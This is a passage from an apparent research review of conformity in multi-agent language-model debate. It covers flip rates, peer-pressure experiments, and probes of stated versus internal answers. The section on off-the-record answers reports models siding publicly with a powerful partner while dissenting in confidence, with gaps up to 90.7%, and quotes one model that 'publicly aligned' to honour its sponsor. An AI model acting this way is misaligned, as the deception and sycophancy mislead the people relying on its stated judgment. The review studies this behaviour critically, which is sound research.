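The main experiment in the revised version uses 500 cases. The prompt tells the agent that its earlier answer was the correct one, then shows it a peer that supports a particular wrong answer. The peer's message takes one of four forms:

- the answer alone;
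- an assertion of the answer without reasoning;
- generic text that never addresses the question, for example that the option "fits the overall context of the question";
- a plausible but wrong argument about the question itself, for example one that blames a patient's sinus infection on an immune disorder.

The Chinese models DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus received the same questions and messages as GPT-4o. The table shows how often each model still gave the correct answer.

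| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 32.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% |
| Assertion | 34.6% | 73.2% | 59.8% |
| Generic text | 20.8% | 85.8% | 60.0% |
| Specific wrong argument | 10.8% | 59.6% | 40.8% |

All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when they received the specific argument. Compared with generic text, it raised adoption by 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. This suggests that the models responded to the argument's content, though the messages also differed in length and presentation.

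Generic text had no consistent effect across models. Compared with a bare assertion, it raised adoption by 13.4 points for GPT-4o, lowered it by 12.0 points for DeepSeek, and made almost no difference for Qwen. The claim that models treat the appearance of reasoning as evidence therefore fits GPT-4o in this experiment, but not DeepSeek.

#### Why the rates look so high

The experimenters selected cases linked to susceptibility, so GPT-4o's low scores in this table don't mean that a single peer would usually persuade it to abandon a correct answer. In 247 of the 500 cases, the prompt attributed a correct answer to GPT-4o that it had not given. In 193 of those, GPT-4o had originally given the same wrong answer as the peer, so some of the apparent conformity may be GPT-4o returning to its own answer. The comparison with the other two models is also unfair to GPT-4o, because the cases came from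 its answers and not theirs.

A fairer comparison used 14,055 cases in which GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly. Each model then saw three anonymous peers support the same wrong answer and one support the correct answer. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.05% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.91%. These rates are far lower than those for disputed questions, probably because most questions in this comparison were easy for both models.

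Another version of the 500-case experiment used different messages and also included a no-peer control. GPT-4o chose the prepared wrong answer in 8.2% of cases when it was alone and in 63.6% when it saw one peer give that answer. Generic text raised the figure by another 2.0 points, and a specific wrong argument raised it by a further 12.2. In these cases, the peer's bare answer had a much larger effect than the reasons given for it.

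In the control, GPT-4o worked alone, and the prompt presented the correct answer as its own previous answer. It gave that answer 84.4% of the time, although it had originally answered correctly in only about half the cases. This attribution was probably part of the reason. The result supports the possibility, raised by Qian's results, that some of an agent's stability comes from repeating an answer already attributed to it.

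### How instability varies

The flip rate in the no-peer control depends heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro, it was six times as high for Qwen3-Plus as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Model | Disputed questions | Changed when alone | Conformity among stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 11.91% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 36.98% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74.07% | 38.7% |

Each model has its own set of disputed questions, so the rows don't compare the models on the same questions. The rates also change with the benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek changed 40.33% of its answers when alone, slightly more than GPT-4o (39.24%). GPT-4o's rate on MMLU-Pro also varied by subject, from 24.3% in history to 46.6% in maths.

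Subtracting one flip rate from another can mislead, as Qwen's results show. Its flip rate fell from 74.07% alone to 47.83% when it saw its peers' answers, so subtraction would suggest that the peers only made it more stable. Yet 38.7% of the pairs that kept the same answer in the control run adopted a peer's answer. Seeing other answers may have made some agents more stable and led others to change, but Qwen is so unstable that many of the pairs that kept their answer in the control run probably did so by chance.

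In the table, conformity rises with instability, as we would expect if some of the measured conformity were instability. But this pattern doesn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen was the least stable model and had the lowest conformity rate (20.0%). On the same benchmark, raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 increased its flip rate when answering alone from 39% to 47%, but its conformity rate stayed between 26% and 29%. If most of the measured conformity were instability, the conformity rate should have risen too.

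#### "Answer again" or "reconsider"?

The wording of the request also affects how often an agent changes its answer. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA-Diamond question three times, then used two different prompts to ask it to answer again. Both prompts showed the earlier answer without its reasoning, and neither mentioned any peers. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when prompted with "Please answer this question again" and 16.7% when prompted with "Please reconsider this question".

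Changing one verb almost doubled the flip rate, perhaps because "reconsider" suggests that something was wrong with the first answer. These rates are lower than the 39.24% above because they cover all 198 questions, including those on which the agents agreed from the start.

This doesn't invalidate the main comparison, since all three conditions used "reconsider". But 36.98% is how often GPT-4o changes its answer on disputed questions when given this request, not how often it does so in general. A debate study that tells agents to "reconsider" needs a control with the same word to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the peers.

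Prompt wording can also make agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers. In a further test, the prompt told agents to change their first answer only if they could identify a concrete reason it was wrong. This reduced both harmful and helpful switches to peers' answers, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

### Does it matter what the peers say?

Even when peers change an agent's answer, the group may not benefit. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, seeing the peers' reasons made individual agents more accurate. But a majority vote over their answers was no more accurate than one taken after each agent had reconsidered alone, and the exchange used 57% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*) suggest that debate needs varied initial views and a reliable way for agents to communicate their confidence, and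 that ordinary debate lacks both.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separate the effect of the debate format from the effect of its content. They ran teams of ten copies of one small model for three rounds, under three conditions:

- In debate, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning.
- In self-correction, each agent revised its answer alone.
- In the noise control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems.

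The noise control has a similar purpose to Qian's filler text. It keeps the extra text and the request to revise but removes anything the peers have said about the problem. The table shows the percentage accuracy of each team's vote after three rounds and of a single agent answering once. GSM-Hard contains school maths problems with awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains exam questions in five subjects, including college physics and formal logic.

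| Model and test | Single answer | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

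In the first row, debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy, but the self-correction and unrelated-message controls did slightly better. Voting can't explain the whole gain either. After the first round, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote at that stage could have exceeded that score. Much of the improvement must have come from the chance to revise.

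The messages in the noise control contained coherent solutions to other problems, and a worked solution to one maths problem might help an agent with another. The comparison therefore shows that messages about the same problem were no more useful to Qwen than messages about different ones, but it doesn't show that any extra text would have worked as well.

#### How much of the agreement came from debate?

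Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of debate's failure to agents uncritically adopting the majority's answer, which they report happening in up to 85.5% of cases. That figure comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, where 87.2% of the agents already gave their team's most common answer before reading any messages. It seems to count every agent that ended up with the majority answer, including those that started with it, because too few agents started with a different answer for 85.5% of them to have switched.

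Comparing debate with self-correction gives a better estimate. After three rounds on MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of Qwen agents agreed with their team's most common answer in debate and 81.7% did when working alone, so debate added 8.4 percentage points of agreement. It added 10.5 points for Qwen on GSM-Hard and 21.1 for Llama, but Ministral's agents agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after working alone (55.2%).

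On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents that had a correct answer abandoned it 6.9% of the time in debate, 6.2% of the time alone, and 7.1% of the time with unrelated messages. Almost all of the loss in debate would therefore have happened without it.

Peers can also affect the result by making an agent write more. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard with a limit of 350 tokens per reply, 82.2% of Ministral's replies in the third round of debate were cut off before stating a final answer, compared with 30.3% in self-correction. Debate appeared to be 26.3 percentage points less accurate than self-correction, but the gap was only 3.3 points with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The peers had caused the original gap largely by lengthening Ministral's replies, not by leading it to choose different answers.

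These results come mostly from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In a preliminary test on 100 questions per benchmark, Qwen3-8B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers per round of debate. On MMLU-Hard, teams of Qwen3-8B agents scored 90.0% after debate and 87.0% after self-correction. With only 100 questions, that gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that peer messages are equally unhelpful to stronger models.

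## When an agent gives in, has its position changed or only its statement?

An agent that adopts its peers' answer may have dropped its own, or it may be giving an answer that it would not give in another setting. A conformity rate counts both cases the same way. Researchers have tried three ways to tell them apart.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent in private | Whether its answer depends on who will read it | Which of the two answers, if either, is the sincere one |
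| Read the probabilities of its words | Whether support for an answer has weakened without a switch | Whether the model is sure of the claim or only of the wording |
| Examine its internal activations | Whether information behind the old answer is still present | Whether the model accepts that information |

### Private answers before and after a debate

In the earlier work on private answers, a 2024 study, Baltaji and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents national personas and put them in groups of five to discuss survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered alone before and after the discussion. Both times, the researchers told it that responses were anonymous and that other participants would not see them.

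In a debate on whether the European Union should admit Ukraine within ten years, the Italian agent opposed admission in private and argued against it in the discussion, but afterwards it privately answered "favor". It never conceded in public, so someone who read only the transcript would think it was still firmly opposed.

The totals are harder to interpret than this example. When one agent disagreed with the other four at the start, it gave a different private answer after the debate 53.5% of the time. Peer influence may explain only part of this, because the four agents in the majority also changed their private answers 46.4% of the time, and 29.0% of agents changed theirs even in groups that started out unanimous. Only about half of the lone dissenters that changed (51.8%) moved to the answer the group had settled on.

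Baltaji and colleagues looked for a pattern that resembles human conformity, in which an agent voices its teammates' view in the discussion but gives a different answer in private both before and after. Lone dissenters whose private answer stayed the same voiced a different answer in the debate 43% of the time. But in groups that started out unanimous, the figure was 71%, which pressure from a majority can't explain because no peer had begun with a different answer. The debate prompt told agents to take a stance and defend it, which may have pushed some of them into new positions. The researchers also acknowledge that agents sometimes made mistakes when summarizing each other's replies.

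The study also lacks a control condition without peers, and only the second of its two private questions told agents to think step by step. After debates, 15.6% of private answers matched neither the agent's own first answer nor anything any agent had said. Much of the change in private answers may therefore be instability.

### On and off the record at the same moment

Asking an agent for its public and off-the-record answers at the same point in the debate avoids most of these problems. Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*. Two agents running on the same model discussed a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. On each turn, an agent gave a public answer, which its partner saw, and an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential. Each answer came from a separate call to the model, with the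 same role description and public history, and the history never included off-the-record answers.

The experimenters call a difference between the two answers "divergence". "Public-private gap" is a clearer name, since the difference is within one agent rather than between agents.

There were three scenarios, each with one agent that had something to lose by disagreeing:

- An early-career researcher and a senior coauthor decide whether to submit a paper now or finish the experiments first.
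- A mid-level manager and a senior leader decide whether to promote the leader's favoured candidate.
- A policy director and the chair of a coalition of environmental groups decide whether to endorse a climate bill with weak enforcement.

With only these roles, the first agent in each pair gave different public and off-the-record answers on 2.8% of turns. The experimenters then added a few sentences that made it advantageous to agree with the partner. Some described a past favour, such as the senior leader having secured the manager's promotion. Others described future power, such as the senior coauthor chairing the committee that will decide the researcher's tenure. With these additions, the share of turns on which the two answers differed rose to 39.9%.

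Adding sentences that supported the agent's original view, such as a story about losing a race to publish, left the gap at 0.5%. The partner, which had nothing to lose, had a gap of 0.6% under the same pressure. So neither a longer prompt nor the promise of confidentiality was enough to make the two answers differ, and the agent also needed a reason to please its partner.

In one promotion debate, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first opposed the promotion in both its public and confidential answers. From the second round on, it supported the promotion in public but still opposed it in confidence. In its last confidential answer, it wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence".

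#### A small gap does not mean that an agent held firm

The average hides large differences between models. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also report how often each agent sided with its partner, which makes the gap easier to interpret. The table shows the results for cases where the partner would later have power over the agent.

| Model | Sided with partner in public | Sided with partner off the record | Public-private gap |
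|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.3% | 21.3% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 33.3% | 25.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

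Flash-Lite gave in on a third of its turns in this setting, but it did so in private as well as in public, so it has no gap between the two. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's movement towards its partner also appeared in both its public and private answers. DeepSeek sided with its partner more often in private than in public.

Across all ten models and both kinds of pressure, the agent sided with its partner in about 49% of public answers and 18% of off-the-record ones. Without the pressure, both averages were below 3%. Part of the concession therefore persisted off the record, but this doesn't show that the partner's arguments persuaded the agent. In one off-the-record answer, DeepSeek said its "actual view" was to delay the paper, but gave the senior coauthor's "influence on tenure decisions" as a reason.

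The public and private texts differed less than the answers did. With the yes-or-no labels removed, the average embedding similarity between the two texts fell only from 0.730 to 0.660 under pressure, while the share of pairs that an entailment model classified as contradictory rose from 2.1% to 19.4%. The two texts usually covered the same considerations but gave them different weight.

#### Is the off-the-record answer the real one?

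Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat an agent's off-the-record answer as a second output to compare with its public answer, not as better evidence of what the model believes.

Their prompts give a good reason for caution. In two of the three scenarios, the role description gives the agent an opinion. The manager, for example, is told that on the documented evidence alone "your inclination would be to delay the promotion". An agent that opposes the promotion off the record may just be repeating this sentence. The prompt also supplies a motive for hiding the opinion and a confidential place to state it, so a model that continues the story competently will produce a gap between its public and confidential statements.

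An agent's private answers can also change as often as its public ones. In a debate about the manuscript, GPT-OSS-120B switched sides twice, each time in both its private and public answers, and the two did not differ until the fifth round.

Even so, the gap shows that a model's answer can depend on its audience. There is less reason to expect a gap this large in debates among peers, where no agent has power over another, so the 2.8% baseline is the better guide to those debates.

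### Private ratings in human groups

People also say things in public that they don't accept in private, so human groups are a useful comparison. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected discussions among 2,832 people in the United States, in anonymous groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, discussed it one-to-one with each of the other three, and then privately rated it again. Before each conversation, they wrote a short public post. The researchers then had language-model agents play the participants, giving each agent that person's demographic details, opening opinion and first post.

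To measure convergence, Chuang and colleagues calculated how much the standard deviation of a group's stances changed:

$$\Delta SD = SD_{\text{final}} - SD_{\text{initial}}.$$

A negative value means the group's members moved closer together. If two people start at −1.5 and two at +1.5, and they end at −0.5 and +0.5, the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.5, so the change is −1. The study calculates this change once for the public posts and once for the private ratings.

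On seven topics with a known scientific answer, such as whether the planets influence personality, human groups barely converged in either their public statements or their private ratings. Groups of agents converged strongly in both, so their agreement wasn't confined to what they said in public.

Another possible explanation for the agents' convergence is that their personas wear off as the conversation gets longer. An agent playing someone who believes in astrology holds an opinion that the underlying model would probably reject. If the persona wears off, the agents may converge on the model's usual answer without persuading each other. Fine-tuning one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the human conversations brought its convergence much closer to the human level, both in public and in private.

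The human data can't establish how often people conform, because the spread of a group's opinions doesn't show how each person's public stance compares with their private one. The setting also put little pressure on participants to conform, since they were anonymous strangers who would never meet again and had little reason to hide a disagreement.

### What token probabilities add

Asking an agent a private question produces another piece of text, whereas token probabilities can be taken from the text the agent is already writing. Qian's probes used these probabilities to test support for particular options. Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) instead used the probabilities of all the words in an agent's reasoning in *The Confident Liar*.

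One agent, the Constructor, argued that an essay deserved a score in a certain range, and another, the Auditor, looked for faults in that argument. For each token, the researchers recorded the log probability that the model had given it,

$$\ell_t=\log p(t_t\mid t_{<t},x,c),$$

where $t_{<t}$ is the text so far, $x$ the essay and $c$ the marking criteria. A separate language model judged the quality of the reasoning and marked critical failures.

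Low confidence was a fairly good sign of a critical failure in the Constructor's reasoning, with a detection score of 0.804 (0.5 is chance), but a weaker sign for the Auditor, with a score of 0.634. Confidence also tracked the judge's ratings about twice as closely for the Constructor as for the Auditor.

The probabilities were therefore less informative for the agent assigned to object. Keramati and colleagues have results only for essay scoring so far, and they judged the reasoning by a model's assessment of it, not by whether it was correct.

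Token probabilities measure how predictable the next word is, which is different from how strongly a model supports a claim. After three peers have given the same answer, "I agree" may be a very predictable continuation. A high probability would then not show whether the agent would repeat the concession in another context.

### Reading a fact that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first tried to read an agent's preferred multiple-choice letter from its activations, the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. To test the method on answers they knew were hidden, they had a coordinator tell agents which letter to report, whatever their own answer. The method failed to detect the hidden answers, ranking the agents' own letters first in 0 of 1,000 cases.

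They therefore stopped looking for the answer and looked for a fact the agent would need to reach it. The experiment works as follows:

1. An agent completes a statement such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is...". This takes two steps, from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the intermediate fact, or "bridge". Ni and Zou used only statements that the model could complete correctly, both in one go and one step at a time.
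2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. They give no reasons, and nobody mentions Spain or Italy.
3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again.
4. Just before the agent writes its answer, a program reads the model's activations and checks whether they point to Spain.

For the last step, the program takes the model's internal state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and translates it into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

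$$\text{scores}_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),\qquad J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

In the Jacobian lens, $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final layer $L$, and $W_U$ is the part of the model that turns its final state into words. The older logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, so it treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one.

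A bridge counts as present if it is among the 100 highest-scoring tokens. Some countries might score well by chance, so the same check is run on a control bridge, which belongs to an unrelated question and appears nowhere in the conversation. The readout is the bridge's rate of being present minus the control's, averaged over layers chosen in advance. If Spain is present in 90% of readings and the control in 5%, the readout is 0.85.

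#### Results for the four models

Ni and Zou ran three versions of the test. The first kept the agent's first answer in the conversation, the second replaced that answer with "(answer submitted)", and the third removed the first turn, so that the agent answered for the first time after hearing its peers. The table shows readouts for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, answer visible | Readout | Gave in, answer hidden | Readout | Gave in, no first answer | Readout |
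|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 | 62% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 | 77% | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 | 43% | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 | 60% | 0.39 |

When the first answer was visible, three of the four models still represented the original bridge while stating the peers' answer, but Llama barely did. All four represented it when the first answer was hidden or absent. The logit lens detected almost nothing in the same layers when the answer was visible (0.06 or less).

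Hiding the first answer also changed Qwen3.5-4B's behaviour, making it give in eleven times as often. Its resistance when the answer was visible must have come largely from reading that answer, which fits the evidence from Qian and from Hao and colleagues that agents tend to repeat an answer already attributed to them.

The size of the readout depends on a generous threshold, which counts the bridge if it is among the top 100 tokens. If the bridge has to be among the top 10, the visible-answer readout falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for the other three models. The readout was also lower when agents gave in than when their peers agreed with them. On the same questions, it was between 6% (Llama) and 89% (Qwen3.5-4B) as high. When Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in for three rounds in a row, the readout fell from 0.86 to 0.54.

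The church example also makes the effect look clearer than it was. Almost no agent gave in on questions about capitals, and most of the evidence comes from questions such as which country a person was born in, where the bridge is a city.

#### Can the original answer be restored?

If the old premise is still usable, strengthening it might bring the old answer back. Ni and Zou tested this by shifting the activations of agents that had given in towards the original bridge, then checking whether the most likely next token was the start of the original answer.

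| Model | Push towards original bridge | Push towards control bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 41% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | at most 4% | at most 4% |

In Llama, the push towards the original bridge restored the original answer in 0% of cases, so it worked only in the two Qwen models. The evidence for the larger Qwen model is weak because the uncertainty ranges for the two bridges touch. Ni and Zou also chose the best strength of push after seeing the results, and they call this part exploratory. A push towards the original answer itself worked in all four models (66% to 98%), so a faulty technique doesn't explain the failure in Gemma and Llama.

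### A suppressed position or a trace of the question?

These results may mean that the agent still holds its old position but has stopped stating it. Another check by Ni and Zou partly supports this. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the wrong answer whatever they believed, the readout fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the other models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when agents answered alone. The agents could see the question the whole time, so its text alone isn't enough to make the bridge readable from the activations. An agent that has a high readout when it gives in to its peers therefore seems to be working out the first step of the correct answer while stating a different answer.

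In the same check, the bridge mostly disappeared even though the agents were following an order and had been given no reason to change their minds. A low readout therefore proves little, and Llama's 0.03 is not evidence that its peers persuaded it.

The other reading is that the model works out the bridge whenever it tries to answer the question, whatever it concludes. The runs without a first answer support this reading. Agents in those runs had no earlier position to suppress, yet their readouts were about as high as those of agents whose first answer was hidden. Agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind the peers' answer more strongly than agents that had only heard that answer mentioned. If representing a bridge were enough to count as holding a private position, the agents that gave in would, on average, hold two incompatible positions.

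The intervention doesn't decide between the readings either, because the push supplies the information it is meant to reveal. Pushing the agent towards Spain may make it answer "Madrid" even if no trace of Spain was left. A useful comparison would be to push it towards an unrelated country, such as Japan, and count how often it answers "Tokyo". If it did so as often as it answered "Madrid", the intervention would show only that the agent can still name capitals.

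Ni and Zou claim that the agent represents the premise, not that the agent believes it. A premise is also only part of a position, so an agent can represent that the church is in Spain and still defer to its peers on the final answer.

Private answers and activations would be more convincing evidence together than apart. An experimenter could request a confidential answer from each agent that gave in, then check whether agents with a high activation readout return to their original answer more often. The prompt should not tell the agent what it thinks, and a control group should answer again without the promise of confidentiality.

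It is uncertain how much this matters for real debates, because scripted unanimous peers are an extreme case. When Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely, few agents gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one on a question they demonstrably knew. This happened 29 times for Llama and at most 6 times for any other model. In Llama's 29 cases, the agents still represented their original bridge (0.20). But for all four models, choosing each agent's answer from its activations made the group's first-round vote slightly less accurate than using its stated answer.

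## When agents agree, do they agree for the same reasons?

Two agents that choose the same option still hold different positions if their reasons differ. A vote counts them the same, but a new fact that undermines one agent's reasons may leave the other's intact. Finding such cases requires comparing the agents' conclusions and their reasoning separately.

### Four combinations of reasoning and conclusion

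Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, make both comparisons in a study of content moderation. Five agents run on the same model, and each has a prompt that stresses a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent separately decides whether to keep or remove a comment and explains its decision.

The researchers embed the agents' explanations and average the cosine similarity over all ten pairs of agents. They call the reasoning "convergent" if the average reaches a threshold and "divergent" if it doesn't. They call the result "agreement" if a large enough share of the agents makes the same decision, and "disagreement" otherwise.

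The table shows the four resulting states. The examples are invented, use two agents for simplicity, and concern a comment that calls a party's voters "parasites". The last column shows how much human annotators disagreed about the real comments in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| State | Example | Comments | Human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Both agents say the comment dehumanizes a group, and both remove it. | 24 | 0.638 |
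| Divergent agreement | One removes it because it dehumanizes a group, the other because the forum bans party politics. | 118 | 0.351 |
| Convergent disagreement | Both say it is a political opinion that dehumanizes a group. One puts the harm first and removes it, and the other puts free expression first and keeps it. | 76 | 0.782 |
| Divergent disagreement | One reads it as abuse and removes it. The other thinks the writer is mocking people who talk this way, and keeps it. | 382 | 0.751 |

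The agents agreed on 142 of the study's 600 comments, and in 118 of those cases (83%) their reasoning diverged. This suggests that agents usually agree for different reasons, but the figure depends on the similarity threshold, which the study does not report. With a lower threshold, some of the 118 comments would count as agreement with similar reasoning.

The counts also give a reason to doubt the similarity measure. The agents agreed on 24.0% of the comments where their reasoning was convergent (24 of 100) and on 23.6% of those where it was divergent (118 of 500). We would expect agents with the same reasons to reach the same conclusion more often. The agents may have weighed shared reasons differently, but the embeddings may also have mostly measured the comments' topics.

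Wawer and Chudziak treat convergent agreement, where agents agree for the same reasons, as the simplest case to automate. But human annotators disagreed much more about those comments than about the ones where the agents agreed for different reasons. With only 24 comments, this difference could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that plainly abusive or plainly harmless comments may have given every agent a reason for the same decision, whatever its prompt emphasized.

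Their follow-up study, *Knowing When to Escalate*, used 1,000 comments. It does report its thresholds, which were an average similarity of 0.72 and the same decision from at least four of the five agents. The researchers chose 0.72 because it best predicted human disagreement on a separate set of comments. They did not check whether agents whose similarity was above 0.72 gave the same reasons. The four states predicted human disagreement only slightly better (a correlation of 0.41) than similarity alone did (0.38).

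Wawer and Chudziak also suggest that divergent agreement makes a decision more robust, because the agents reached it through independent reasons. That is plausible for agents that worked separately, as theirs did, but less so after a debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three agents that started with a 2–1 split and became unanimous. These groups settled on the original majority's answer on 73% to 83% of questions. When they did, the third agent's vote was weak additional evidence for the answer, because that agent had changed its mind after reading the other two.

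### Comparing reasons step by step

An average over the whole panel also includes agents that reached a different conclusion. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, compare only the agents that chose the winning answer. Their measure, CARA (Cross-Agent Reasoning Alignment), works as follows:

1. Find the majority answer and keep only the agents that gave it. If no two agents share an answer, leave the question out.
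2. Split each agent's explanation into steps, using its numbered points or, if there are none, its sentences.
3. Score every step of one agent against every step of the other. If an entailment model gives a probability above 0.7 that the two steps contradict each other, the score is −1. Otherwise, it is the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
4. Keep only the best score for each step, and average these best scores.

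If agent 1 has $m$ steps, agent 2 has $n$ steps, and $s_{kl}$ is the score for agent 1's step $k$ against agent 2's step $l$, the score for the pair is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_{k}\max_{l}s_{kl}}{m}+\frac{\sum_{l}\max_{k}s_{kl}}{n}\right).$$

Wang and Yang average this over all pairs of agreeing agents, then add 1 and halve the result to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

In step 3, a contradiction overrides similarity because embeddings tend to score opposite statements as similar. But step 4 largely cancels the override. Suppose two agents recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat. Both begin by noting that the heart is beating too slowly. Agent 1 then says, correctly, that atropine blocks muscarinic receptors, while Agent 2 says that it stimulates beta receptors.

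Suppose the two opening steps score 0.9 against each other, the two claims about receptors score −1, and the remaining pairs score 0.4 because they share a topic. The best score for each claim about receptors is then 0.4, so the −1 is not counted. The average of the best scores is 0.65, which becomes 0.825 on the final scale, even though the agents contradict each other on how the drug works.

In the published results, too, the override lowered the final score by at most about 0.006 in every condition, compared with similarity alone. In practice, CARA therefore mostly measures embedding similarity.

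Wang and Yang also report a contradiction rate. Their formula counts a step only if its best score is −1, meaning it contradicts every step in the other explanation. The reported rates can't have come from that formula. If 14.4% of best scores were −1, CARA could hardly exceed 0.856, but the paper reports 0.896 for the condition with that rate. The rate probably counts steps that contradict their most similar counterpart.

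#### Did debate make the reasoning diverge?

In the main experiment, three copies of Qwen2.5-72B debated 499 medical questions from MedThink-Bench for one round. The table also includes a second protocol, described below.

| Condition | Contradiction rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Before standard debate | 0.144 | 0.801 |
| After standard debate | 0.054 | 0.769 |
| Before Grounded Debate Protocol | 0.137 | 0.836 |
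| After Grounded Debate Protocol | 0.127 | 0.914 |

After standard debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their explanations also became less similar. Wang and Yang call this the "consistency illusion", because the agents appear to agree more while their reasoning diverges. On MedQA, a set of four-option exam questions, contradictions fell from 0.104 to 0.035 and similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.787.

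Contradictions may have fallen partly because more questions were excluded after the debate. The measure covers only questions on which at least two agents share an answer. On MedThink-Bench, this excluded 28 questions before the debate and 71 afterwards, and the excluded questions were probably harder than the rest. As a worst case, Wang and Yang gave every question excluded after the debate a contradiction rate of 1. This raised the post-debate rate to 0.188, above the 0.161 of a panel that voted without debating, so the finding reversed.

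But that comparison is unfair because the voting panel had 29 excluded questions of its own. If the same rule applies to every condition, the rates are about 0.19 before debate, 0.19 after it and 0.21 for the voting panel. In this worst case, the fall in contradictions nearly disappears on MedThink-Bench and becomes a rise on MedQA, where the number of excluded questions rose from 2 to 76. The worst case is extreme, however. If contradictions were as common among the excluded questions as in the voting panel, the rate on MedThink-Bench would still fall to 0.069.

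The fall in similarity is small, and a change in wording could explain it. The final instruction in the debate round asks only for an answer in a set format, although the earlier request for step-by-step reasoning remains in the conversation. Agents may therefore have written shorter explanations. When there are fewer steps to compare, a step's best match tends to be less similar, even if the reasons haven't changed. In a sample of 100 questions, 5% of the agreeing agents gave no reasoning steps after debate.

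Another result suggests that some content did disappear. Medical experts had listed the main points of reasoning for each MedThink-Bench question. Independent panels covered 88.8% of those points, and panels that had debated covered 80.2%. But a panel can leave out a point without its agents disagreeing about it.

Human ratings give little support to the idea that a low CARA score means different reasoning. Three medically trained annotators rated 50 pairs of explanations on a five-point scale. Their ratings correlated only weakly with CARA (0.26), and with so few pairs the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Even the third of pairs with the lowest CARA scores had an average rating of 4.00 ("substantially aligned"). All 50 pairs came from agents that agreed on the answer, which limited how much the scores could vary.

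High CARA scores are no more reliable. In another check, pairs of agents that had chosen different answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95, a range that includes the average of 0.881 after standard debate. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated the pairs with different answers only 2 or 3 out of 5, but gave pairs that agreed after standard debate an average of 4.50.

The results therefore show that the agents' explanations shared less text after debate, but not that the agents agreed for less compatible reasons.

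#### A protocol that raises similarity

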